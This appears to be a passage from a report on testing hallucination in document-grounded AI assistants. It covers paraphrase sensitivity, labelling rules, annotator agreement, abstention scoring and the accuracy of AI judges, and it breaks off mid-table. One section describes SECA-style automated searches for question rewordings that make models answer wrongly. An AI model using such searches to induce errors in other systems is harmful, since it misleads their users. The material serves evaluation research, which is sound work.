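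Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as consistent if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. They class anything lower as randomness, even when the standard prompt happens to produce the right answer. By this rule, the invented assistant above is consistently right on one question, consistently wrong on another and random on the other three. Its accuracy is 60%, but an employee can rely on it for only 20% of the questions.

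Consistent and random errors need different repairs. In a company, a consistent error probably points to an outdated document or a bad instruction, which someone can find and correct. A random error is a reason to make the assistant abstain more often. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were consistent, while Med-HALT had many more random ones. Ganesh and colleagues also examined four methods of detecting hallucinations, which mostly rely on the model's own uncertainty. The methods separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones much better than right answers from wrong ones, so they would probably miss the invented rule about part-time staff.

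The 60% figure is not a reliable estimate for a policy assistant. A model that scores 35% on a multiple-choice exam is often guessing, and a guess can easily change with the order of the options. An assistant given the right passage is much less likely to guess. The tested models are also old, the largest having 30 billion parameters, and all the tests were multiple choice. With free text, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing, and a judge model can itself be sensitive to its prompt.

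### Wording also changes the search

In a RAG system, the employee's wording determines which passages the model receives. Ganesh and colleagues studied this with two tests based on Wikipedia, using ten automatic paraphrases of each question and BM25, a standard keyword search method. Retrieval made more answers consistently right. But many errors that had been consistent across paraphrases became random, and when a question's answers were random, its paraphrases were much more likely to have retrieved different documents.

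BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. If the policy uses "carry over" and an employee types "roll over", the search may miss the leave policy and return a page about pension transfers. The model then answers from the wrong page, although it would have answered correctly from the right one.

The link between unstable searches and unstable answers is plausible but not established. Nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and a paraphrase that changes the question should retrieve a different document. Hard questions could also cause both kinds of instability.

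Searching by meaning does not remove the problem. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the model decides whether and when to search. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model QwQ-32B had these accuracies.

| Search method | Original questions | With spelling errors | Rewritten by people |
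|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 63.4% | 50.6% | Not given here |
| By meaning (Contriever) | 59.2% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

The spelling errors are worse than most staff would make. In one example, software turned "Who is the child of the director" into "Who is ght childer ar the directer". The human rewrites are better evidence, although people rewrote only 100 of the 500 questions, so that comparison may be less precise. Human rewording also changed whether the model searched at all in up to 55% of cases. A model that skips the search and answers from memory has no passage to ground its answer in.

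*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) proposes separating the effect of paraphrasing on the search from its effect on the model. To measure the effect on the search, the tester compares the passages retrieved for two paraphrases and divides the number found in both sets by the number of distinct passages across them. If each paraphrase retrieves five passages and three are the same, the overlap is 3 of 7, or 43%. To measure the effect on the model, the tester supplies the same passages with every paraphrase and compares the answers. If the overlap is low but the answers from fixed passages are stable, this suggests that the search needs fixing.

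Documents and search results can vary as well as question wording. *RARE* (2025) tested changes to each separately and found that every model was weakest on changes to the documents. A test that only rewrites questions can therefore miss a larger problem, such as two versions of the same policy among the documents.

### Variation when nobody changes a word

A question can also get different answers when its wording stays the same. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied Adobe's deployed assistant for questions about product documentation. They asked each of 739 questions ten times without changing anything. The assistant retrieved the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

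The answers varied too. Ten runs of each question gave 45 pairs of answers to compare, or 33,255 pairs across all questions. A judge model found that the two answers differed in substance in 8,092 pairs, about 24%. The search was the largest source of these differences, at 44%. Often the model had started with a different number of parallel searches.

A tester who tried one paraphrase per question on this assistant could easily blame the wording for differences that would have appeared anyway. Repeating the original wording as well would show how often the answers differ when the wording stays the same. If two runs of the same wording disagree 24% of the time and two runs of different wordings disagree 30% of the time, the wording accounts for about six percentage points. Ganesh and colleagues avoided the problem in their multiple-choice tests by taking the option to which the model assigned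 the highest probability, which involves no random sampling.

### Checking that a variant asks the same question

Rewording a question in a way that changes the correct answer makes a good assistant look unstable. "Will I lose any of my 8 days?" seems close to the original holiday question, but the correct answer changes from "no, only five carry over" to "yes, three". Both answers follow from the same five-day limit, so the tester should compare the facts in the replies, not their opening words. "Can I carry over leave?" is a worse variant because it leaves out the eight days, so "yes, up to five" becomes a complete answer.

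In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) set five conditions for a rewritten prompt. The rewrite and the original must imply each other, and the rewrite must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same right answer. They used a model to check these conditions and compared its decisions with those of two people. The model passed every rewrite that the people accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the rewrites it passed and the other rejected 32%. Such a checker can discard bad rewrites with little effort, but a person still needs to review the ones it passes.

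Mizrahi and colleagues manually checked thousands of automatically generated paraphrases of instructions and accepted 90% in one benchmark and 84% in another. They found that keeping the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of models, and concluded that manual checking was unnecessary for their purpose.

That conclusion does not extend to ambiguity or to the worst case, since one faulty paraphrase is enough to distort either measure for a question. If 10% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has ten, about 65% of the questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. These faulty paraphrases could greatly inflate ambiguity while barely changing the mean.

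For a company test, two people who have not seen the original question could answer each rewrite from the passages. The tester would keep a rewrite only if both answers matched the answer key. To save time, the tester could start with the rewrites where the assistant's answer changed, because ambiguity matters most there.

### Looking for the wordings that cause errors

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured in *HACK* how often ordinary changes to a prompt make a model fail on facts it can state. They asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, general-knowledge questions without any documents. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then repeated those questions under four kinds of prompt, with ten prompts of each kind.

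| Kind of prompt | What it contains | Known answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary requests and standard instructions | 3.7% to 10.6% |
| Truthful | A request for complete accuracy | 4.0% to 11.9% |
| Persona | A particular voice, such as a hesitant user | 4.1% to 12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | A story with typing errors about a student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2% to 13.9% |

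Asking for complete accuracy did not prevent the errors. One model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when asked for truthful responses. Results with the story about Bob, which openly encourages guessing, were at most about three points worse than with the request for accuracy on the same model and questions.

Part of the effect may come from the models having less guidance, because the original prompts included three worked examples and the new ones only one. Most usefully for testers, different kinds of prompt caused different errors. Of the questions that went wrong under at least one of two kinds, only 29% to 47% went wrong under both. Passing a test with polite, well-written prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle hesitant or badly typed ones. Simhi and colleagues also asked people to rate the realistic prompts,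 a simple check that a company could copy, and the raters found them neutral.

SECA automatically searches for wordings that lead a model to answer incorrectly. One model rewrites a question, and the software keeps the rewrites that make the target model more likely to choose a particular wrong option. A second model removes those that change the meaning, and the process repeats from the best remaining rewrites. In one example, "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" becomes "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?"

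Liang, Peng and colleagues ran the search on 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target model had rated the right option most likely. They counted a success if the model chose a wrong option and gave a hallucinated explanation at least once in 30 attempts.

| Target model | Original question, 30 attempts | SECA's rewrite, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
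| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

As the first column of results shows, Llama 3 8B failed on most of the set when the original question was simply repeated 30 times, so rewording added less than 18 points. Rewording mattered much more for Qwen. The successful rewrites tended to be longer than the originals and use a wider vocabulary, which a company could try in its own variants.

SECA reports no meaning errors, but the same model filtered the rewrites and measured the errors, and people disagreed with it on a quarter to a third of the rewrites it passed. Some of the successful rewrites may therefore be different questions from the originals. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) is more open about this risk and warns that its rewrites may change the meaning. Removing context and removing instructions to verify were among the most common changes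 its search made. In one case, a specific question about cutting roof angles became a request for a general guide.

A search for prompt wordings that cause hallucinations can prove that such a wording exists, but it can't measure how often staff will use it. A company should correct the errors the search finds but leave them out of its reported hallucination rate. It should also keep the system prompt unchanged throughout the search. If the search can delete "answer only from these passages", it will find errors in an assistant that no employee uses.

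### Current models with supplied documents

Few published studies vary the prompt wording when testing current models that answer from supplied documents. Jang and colleagues published in April 2026 but used QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, both much weaker than the models that companies now buy. Gupta and colleagues studied a live system in November 2026 but repeated each question without rewording it.

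Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories about a user, compared system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic effect. In one category, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 58% under all three prompts. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate ranged from 4% to 14%, a difference of only five cases out of 50.

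The closest recent work on the effect of earlier turns is *HalluHard* (2026), which measures hallucination over whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. These rates are high partly because the questions are deliberately hard. An average over a conversation also does not show how much the earlier turns contributed.

A company can get more relevant evidence from its own logs, which probably contain several wordings of its most common questions. It could run those wordings under the deployed system prompt, once with live search and once with fixed passages, and repeat one wording of each question as a baseline. The wordings would be realistic because staff wrote them, but someone would still have to check that all the wordings of a question have the same answer.

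## Disagreement over what counts as unsupported

All of these tests rely on someone being able to tell whether the context supports a claim. Most claims are easy to judge, but two careful people who label the hard ones differently will report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

### Seven answers to one passage

Suppose a company's travel policy contains this passage:

"7.1 On overnight trips, employees may claim up to £48.50 a day for meals if they keep itemised receipts. 7.2 Employees must submit claims within 30 days of returning."

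The table shows seven invented answers. The strict rule accepts an answer only if the passage states or necessarily implies it, with the same figures, conditions and section number. The lenient rule also accepts likely inferences, outside facts the labeller knows to be true, rounded figures and wrong section numbers.

| Kind of answer | Answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrase | "You can claim meals up to £48.50 a day on overnight trips if you keep itemised receipts." | Supported | Supported |
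| Necessary inference | "Submitting a claim 40 days after you return breaks the rules." | Supported | Supported |
| Likely inference | "Finance will refuse a claim you submit 40 days after you return." | Unsupported | Supported |
| True fact from outside the passage | "Finance pays claims on the 25th of the month." | Unsupported | Supported |
| Rounded figure | "With itemised receipts, the meal limit on overnight trips is about £50 a day." | Unsupported | Supported |
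| Dropped qualification | "You can claim up to £48.50 a day for meals on overnight trips." | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Wrong citation | "You must submit claims within 30 days of returning (section 7.1)." | Unsupported | Supported |

The hallucination rate per answer is 5 in 7 (71%) under the strict rule and 1 in 7 (14%) under the lenient one. A rule that banned all inference would raise the rate to 86%. Real answers contain fewer hard cases, but the choice of rule can still change the rate a lot. If 100 answers included 4 with clear errors and 8 more that only the strict rule rejects, the rate would be 12% under the strict rule and 4% under the lenient one. A supplier could then cut its published rate by two thirds by changing the rule in its labelling guide, without changing its system.

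Neither rule suits every case. The lenient rule accepts "about £50", even though an employee who spends £50 will lose £1.50. The strict rule rejects an answer that gives the employee the right deadline but the wrong section number.

Published studies also disagree on these points. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) told annotators to ignore wrong citation numbers because users would never see them. Magesh and colleagues counted a legal answer as hallucinated if its source did not support it, which makes sense for lawyers, who have to cite the source themselves.

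Chen and colleagues also let annotators look up general terms outside the passage, but not facts about particular people, dates or events. One answer failed because it called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, a detail that most readers would consider harmless but that the article did not include.

### Contradictions, additions and blank fields

One way to handle such disputes is to record the type of each error. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the unsupported words in nearly 18,000 responses from six models and give each marked phrase one of four labels. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news and described businesses from database records.

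| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant does not take reservations | It takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | It is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

Unsupported content labelled "subtle" can still cause harm. Another response with that label gave a restaurant's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm, when the source gave no times. A customer who relied on it could arrive at the wrong time.

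Niu and colleagues applied a strict rule but flagged two kinds of disputed error so that others could exclude them. One kind is an addition that may be true. Such additions made up 13.5% of all marked phrases and 29% of those in the question-answering task, which is the task closest to what a policy assistant does.

The other arises when a database field is blank and the model treats the blank as "no", for example by writing that a café has no Wi-Fi. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because a blank means that the answer is unknown. This choice greatly affects the comparison between models. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 had 354 marked phrases and GPT-3.5 had 384, but 209 of GPT-4's and 69 of GPT-3.5's came from blank fields. Without those, GPT-4 had 145 and GPT-3.5 had 315.

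### Harmless and questionable additions

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this disagreement in its labels. Its annotators, mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled summaries by ten models. A hallucination is "benign" if it is clearly absent from the passage but supported by common sense, logic or general knowledge, so that a reader would accept it. It is "questionable" if people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. The rest are "unwanted". The table shows, for five of the models, how the hallucination rate per summary rises as each category is added.

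| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63.9% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count. If all hallucinations count, it ties for seventh, behind the much smaller Phi-3 Mini, because it often added things that readers would accept. A company that wants helpful background might prefer Claude to Gemini 1.5 Flash, while one that needs every statement to come from the file would choose Gemini.

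These rates are much higher than the models' usual rates because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Each model's rate is also based on only about 60 summaries, so small differences in rank mean little.

### How far annotators agree

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response independently. They agreed on whether a response contained an error for 91.8% of responses, but agreed on where the errors were for 78.8% of marked phrases.

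Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 43% of RAGTruth responses contained a hallucination. If each annotator had flagged 43% of responses at random, they would have agreed on 0.43² + 0.57², or 51%, of them. Correcting the observed agreement for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.83, which is high.

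Suppose two annotators also agree on 91.8% of a better assistant's answers, but each flags only 5% of them. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, and kappa falls to 0.14. In 1,000 answers, each annotator would flag 50, but only 9 of those would be the same, so almost all of their agreement would come from answers that neither flagged.

When errors are rare, even a few disagreements can produce a low kappa. A company should report the raw counts alongside kappa, including how many answers both annotators flagged. It can also measure agreement on a sample with extra suspected errors, though the resulting kappa will not describe agreement on everyday answers.

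Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear cases, which were labelled either unwanted or free of hallucination. It fell to 0.58 when questionable cases were counted as a separate category and benign ones were treated as acceptable. When annotators worked alone, agreement was as low as 0, which is no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements, but good agreement after discussion does not show that new annotators would make the same decisions from the written definitions.

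Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators on answers with long source texts, some over 90,000 characters. Their agreement was only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two people. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

Some of these errors may come from judging an answer as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. In principle, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five models label each sentence separately, then tested whether the average of the sentence labels or the worst one better predicted the human label. The average was the better predictor for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. People seem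 to label a summary as faithful if most of it is supported.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged, taken from summaries that people had passed, and confirmed 61 as real errors. The sample is small, but the result supports labelling each claim separately and using software to work out the label for the whole answer.

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) labels human-written summaries as faithful by default, including summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection. Zhang and colleagues found stray website text in that collection's summaries that the articles do not support, which casts doubt on test sets that assume human writing is faithful.

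### A system that declines everything

An assistant that declines every question has a per-question hallucination rate of zero, even under the strictest rule. FACTS Grounding filters out evasive answers to prevent a milder form of this problem, but many tests have the opposite problem.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

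OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test in which models answer factual questions without source documents. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% but wrong on only 26%, because it declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank o4-mini first.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer will cost points. Let *t* be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

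*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point; for 75%, it is 3; and for 90%, it is 9.

The argument also applies to RAG, because a model can still raise its score by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. It establishes how a model should behave to get the highest score, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from such scoring. In their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about the incentive. They had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced right answers, so the safer version would have scored lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

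Models do not always respond sensibly to a stated penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models on factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the share, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the penalty. Larger models may do better. The four in the 2026 study declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

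### Two assistants and three scoring rules

Suppose two assistants each receive 100 questions that the company's documents can answer. For simplicity, every grounded answer is also correct and useful.

| | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers | 60 | 80 |
| Ungrounded answers | 4 | 18 |
| Declined | 36 | 2 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 80 |
| Score if each ungrounded answer costs 1 point | 56 | 62 |
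| Score if each ungrounded answer costs 3 points | 48 | 26 |

The bold assistant scores higher with no penalty or a penalty of 1, but the cautious one scores higher with a penalty of 3. They tie when the penalty for an ungrounded answer is about 1.4 points. A company therefore has to decide roughly how many good answers it would give up to avoid one bad one. That number might be less than one for a question about where to park, but it could be dozens for a question about a dismissal procedure.

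With a penalty of 9, the bold assistant scores −82, far below the zero that a system gets by declining every question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting scores across the whole range of thresholds, because an assistant outscores one that always declines only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. That share is 82% for the bold assistant and 94% for the cautious one.

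A simpler approach is to report the hallucination rate per answer alongside coverage, the share of questions answered. The cautious assistant has a rate of 6.3% at 64% coverage, and the bold one has 18.4% at 98%. If the bold assistant also gives a confidence score, the tester can keep only its 64 most confident answers. If fewer than four of those are ungrounded, the bold assistant is better at the same coverage, and the company could set it to decline more often.

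Unanswerable probes need separate scoring that gives a full point instead of zero for declining to answer. Otherwise an assistant gets no credit for the caution these probes are meant to test.

### Whether to weight errors by harm

The case for weighting errors by severity is that a plain count can favour the more dangerous system. If on the same test one assistant gives 20 wrong room numbers and another gives 4 wrong deadlines for parental leave, the second has the lower hallucination rate, but most employers would prefer the first. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue in the 2026 paper that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

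Some tests already weight errors by type. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) checks each response against a list of facts. A response earns 1 point for each fact it gives, 0.5 for each it gets partly right and 0 for each it omits, and it loses 2 for each it contradicts. The total is divided by the number of facts, with each contradicted fact counted twice. With ten facts, a response that gives six and omits the rest scores 0.6. If a response instead gives eight and contradicts two, it scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33, despite getting more facts right.

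The best argument for counting all errors alike is that whoever chooses the weights can decide which system scores better. In the example of the two assistants, the one with 4 serious errors scores better if a serious error counts as less than 5 small ones, and worse if it counts as more. Nobody has measured how many small errors a serious one should count as. The harm also depends on what the employee does with the answer, which the labeller can't know. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect real harm but call this impractical, because harm differs between applications and users.

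A company can avoid most of this dispute by recording the severity of each error and publishing the count at each level before applying any weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can then use their own. Roig similarly reported wrong totals separately from RIKER's fabrication rate. In contrast, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) merges RAGTruth's four labels into one, so a response with any marked phrase counts as hallucinated. This makes detectors easier to compare, but a response that invents a delivery service counts the same as one whose only marked phrase is about a cooked onion.

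### A written rule tested on disputed answers

A company can settle most of these disputes for its own purposes by collecting the answers on which its two labellers disagree and asking whoever is responsible for the policy to decide each case. It can then turn the decisions into a written rule, with an example and a reason for each kind of case. Chen and colleagues use this format in their guide, where annotators also choose the stricter label if two fit equally well.

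The company should then give the rule to two new people, along with disputed answers that weren't used to write it. If they agree with each other and with the policy owner on most of these answers, the rule is clear enough to use. If they keep disagreeing about rounded figures, for example, the rule needs a tolerance, such as accepting rounding only when it can't change what an employee may claim. Even with a clear rule, labellers can overlook errors in long documents, so more than one person should still check the difficult answers.

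A clear rule for what counts as unsupported would not make rates comparable between companies, because each company may need a different rule. A travel agency may want its assistant to add true facts about a city that its brochures leave out, while an insurer may want every sentence to come from the policy document. Even with clear rules and reliable labellers, the two companies would get different rates for the same answers. A common rule would make the rates comparable, but at least one company would then be measuring something it does not care about.

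Publishing the individual labels is more useful than agreeing on one rule. If a supplier marks which unsupported claims are true but missing from the source, which are rounded figures and which are wrong citations, a buyer can recalculate the hallucination rate under its own rule. RAGTruth does this for added claims that may be true.

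## Whether an AI judge can label the answers

People can take weeks to label a large test using a written rule for unsupported claims, whereas an AI judge can do it in minutes. FACTS Grounding, Vectara's leaderboard and many other published tests use automatic labels for this reason. But AI judges make mistakes, and when hallucinations are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the hallucinations.

### How automatic labelling works

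The simplest automatic labeller is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that receives the context, the answer and some instructions, and replies "accurate" or "inaccurate". A trained classifier, such as Vectara's HHEM, is a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to do only this job. Classifiers are cheap to run, but most can't follow the rules in a company's own labelling guide, such as a tolerance for rounded figures.

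Other tools split the answer into claims and test each one against the context. RAGAS, a widely used open-source toolkit, calculates its "faithfulness" score this way. Suppose the holiday assistant replies: "Good question! You can carry over five of your eight days if your manager approves by 15 December. Use them by 31 March, and payroll will pay you for the other three."

| Part of the answer | Claim after splitting | Label |
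|---|---|---|
| "Good question!" | None | Nothing to check |
| "five of your eight days" | An employee with eight unused days can carry over five | Supported by section 4.2 |
| "if your manager approves by 15 December" | The manager must approve by 15 December | Supported by section 4.2 |
| "Use them by 31 March" | Carried-over days expire on 31 March | Supported by section 4.3 |
| "payroll will pay you for the other three" | The company pays for days that do not carry over | Unsupported |

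Three of the four claims are supported, so the score is 0.75. The whole reply would count as ungrounded under a rule that fails an answer for one unsupported claim. The company can also use the labels to identify which statement to investigate.

The splitting step can introduce errors. If the model had copied "Use them by 31 March" without replacing "them", the judge could not have told what expires. Long answers also create more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 19% of fully grounded answers with four claims and 64% of those with twenty.

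For names, dates and amounts, software can search the source document for the value without using a model, much as it would use an answer key. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from the software company FlowX.AI. It looks for an exact match, then a near match, then a match close to an expected label such as "Total:". It also checks that the lines of an invoice add up. An invented total appears nowhere in the invoice, so the search catches it however plausible it looks. But a search can't assess a sentence about payroll policy, and an exact match alone would pass a real figure attached to the wrong year, as in Alban's answer about activity rates. The paper's performance figures are illustrative, so they don't establish how well the method works.

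### How accurate the FACTS judges were

Jacovi and colleagues (2024) tested three judge models, each with seven prompt templates, on about 400 answers that people had already labelled. One template called for a single verdict on the whole answer. Others required the judge to go through the answer sentence by sentence, and some of these also required a supporting quotation from the document.

About 85% of the answers were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have been about 85% accurate. One judge, GPT-4o with a template adapted from another benchmark, came close to passing everything. It was 83.7% accurate but passed 98% of the ungrounded answers.

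Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose templates by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. The published percentages for the template they chose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply these counts.

| Label from people | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Grounded | 39 | 305 | 344 |

For ungrounded answers, precision is the share of flagged answers that really are ungrounded, here 34 of 73, or 47%. Recall is the share of ungrounded answers that the judge flagged, here 34 of 62, or 55%, which is the same as the detection rate. F1 combines the two:

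F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 50% for ungrounded answers and 90% for grounded ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 70.2%. The judge passed 45.16% of the ungrounded answers and flagged 11.34% of the grounded ones. More than half of the answers it flagged were grounded.

The template had a large effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose macro-F1 ranged from 48.8% to 71.5%. It did worst when asked for a single verdict, passing 95% of the ungrounded answers, and even with its best template it passed 56% of them. The other two judges were also lenient when asked for a single verdict, much as people tend to pass a summary if most of it is supported. Stricter templates led judges to flag too many grounded answers. When GPT-4o had to check each sentence a second time, it caught 82% of the ungrounded answers but also flagged 39% of the grounded ones.

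For the second version of FACTS Grounding, in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on 320 labelled answers. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash (macro-F1 65.3%, accuracy 75.9%) and GPT-5 (macro-F1 65.2%, accuracy 71.6%). The table gives detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published results. The 2025 figures for the three older judges were obtained with the original FACTS prompt.

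| Judge | Detection, 2024 answers | False alarms, 2024 answers | Detection, 2025 answers | False alarms, 2025 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 29% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 68% | 27% |

The new judges were better than the old ones on the same answers, but neither was as accurate as passing every answer, which would have scored 79%. All three older judges caught far fewer ungrounded answers in 2025 than in 2024. One possible reason is that newer models make subtler errors. Another is that Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven templates using the same answers on which they reported its error rates, which makes those rates look somewhat better than they are. Much stronger models released since then may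 well be better judges, but a company would have to check this on its own answers.

### Tests of other detectors

Emery and colleagues compared seven products and open models on 6,500 examples, about half of which contained hallucinations. These rates follow from their precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | Prompted, claim by claim | 95% | 37% |
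| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Trained, sentence by sentence | 94% | 32% |
| Quotient Detections | Prompted, sentence by sentence | 93% | 29% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | Trained, whole answer | 92% | 30% |
| Vertex AI Grounding | Closed service from Google | 92% | 45% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Trained, whole answer | 84% | 33% |
| Azure Groundedness | Closed service from Microsoft | 80% | 22% |

The detection rates are probably flattering. Emery and colleagues made many of the hallucinated examples by pairing a summary with an unrelated document, which is much easier to notice than one wrong date in a good reply. They also work for Quotient AI, whose detector had the best overall accuracy. For a company with a fairly good assistant, the false-alarm rates matter more. If 5% of its answers were ungrounded and RAGAS had the error rates in the table, it would flag about 40% of them. (The researchers counted any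 RAGAS score below 1 as a hallucination.)

The ranking of the detectors changed with answer length. On summaries of government reports, MiniCheck was 51% accurate, barely better than chance, while Lynx was 94% accurate. On one set of short sentence pairs, MiniCheck was 92% accurate and Lynx 69%. Emery and colleagues suggest that a detector that checks sentences in isolation loses track of what words like "it" refer to. A company should therefore test a detector on answers as long as the ones its assistant writes.

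Another group of detectors looks for signs that the answering model was unsure. Some compare several answers to the same question, and others examine the model's token probabilities or internal activity. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of these detectors on 17 datasets. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than chance. On the RAGTruth data, the detector PRISM scored 80% with Llama 3.1 8B but only 60% with Qwen3 8B, while MIND scored 65% with Llama and 79% with Qwen. Asking the model how confident it was gave 60% to 68% across four models.

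No type of detector was best in every case, and the strongest ones needed access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models don't usually offer. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so the scores measure agreement with another AI judge rather than with people.

### Correcting the judge's rate

A company that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of ungrounded answers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *d* of the ungrounded answers and a share *f* of the grounded ones, so

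observed rate = *d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *p*

Subtracting *f* and dividing by (*d* − *f*) gives

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

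With the 2024 error rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *d* is 0.548 and *f* is 0.113. An assistant with a true hallucination rate of 3% would appear to have a rate of 12.6%, and one with a true rate of 13% would appear to have a rate of 17.0%. Both would look mediocre to a buyer, although the second hallucinates more than four times as often as the first. Most of the flags for the better system would be false alarms. At a true rate of 20%, the judge's false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out, and above that it reports too few hallucinations.

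The table shows how much the correction can matter. It applies each of the three judges' 2024 error rates to that judge's published verdicts on two models' answers in the public half of FACTS Grounding, before the filter for evasive answers.

| Judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash, flagged | Gemini 1.5 Flash, corrected | o1-preview, flagged | o1-preview, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
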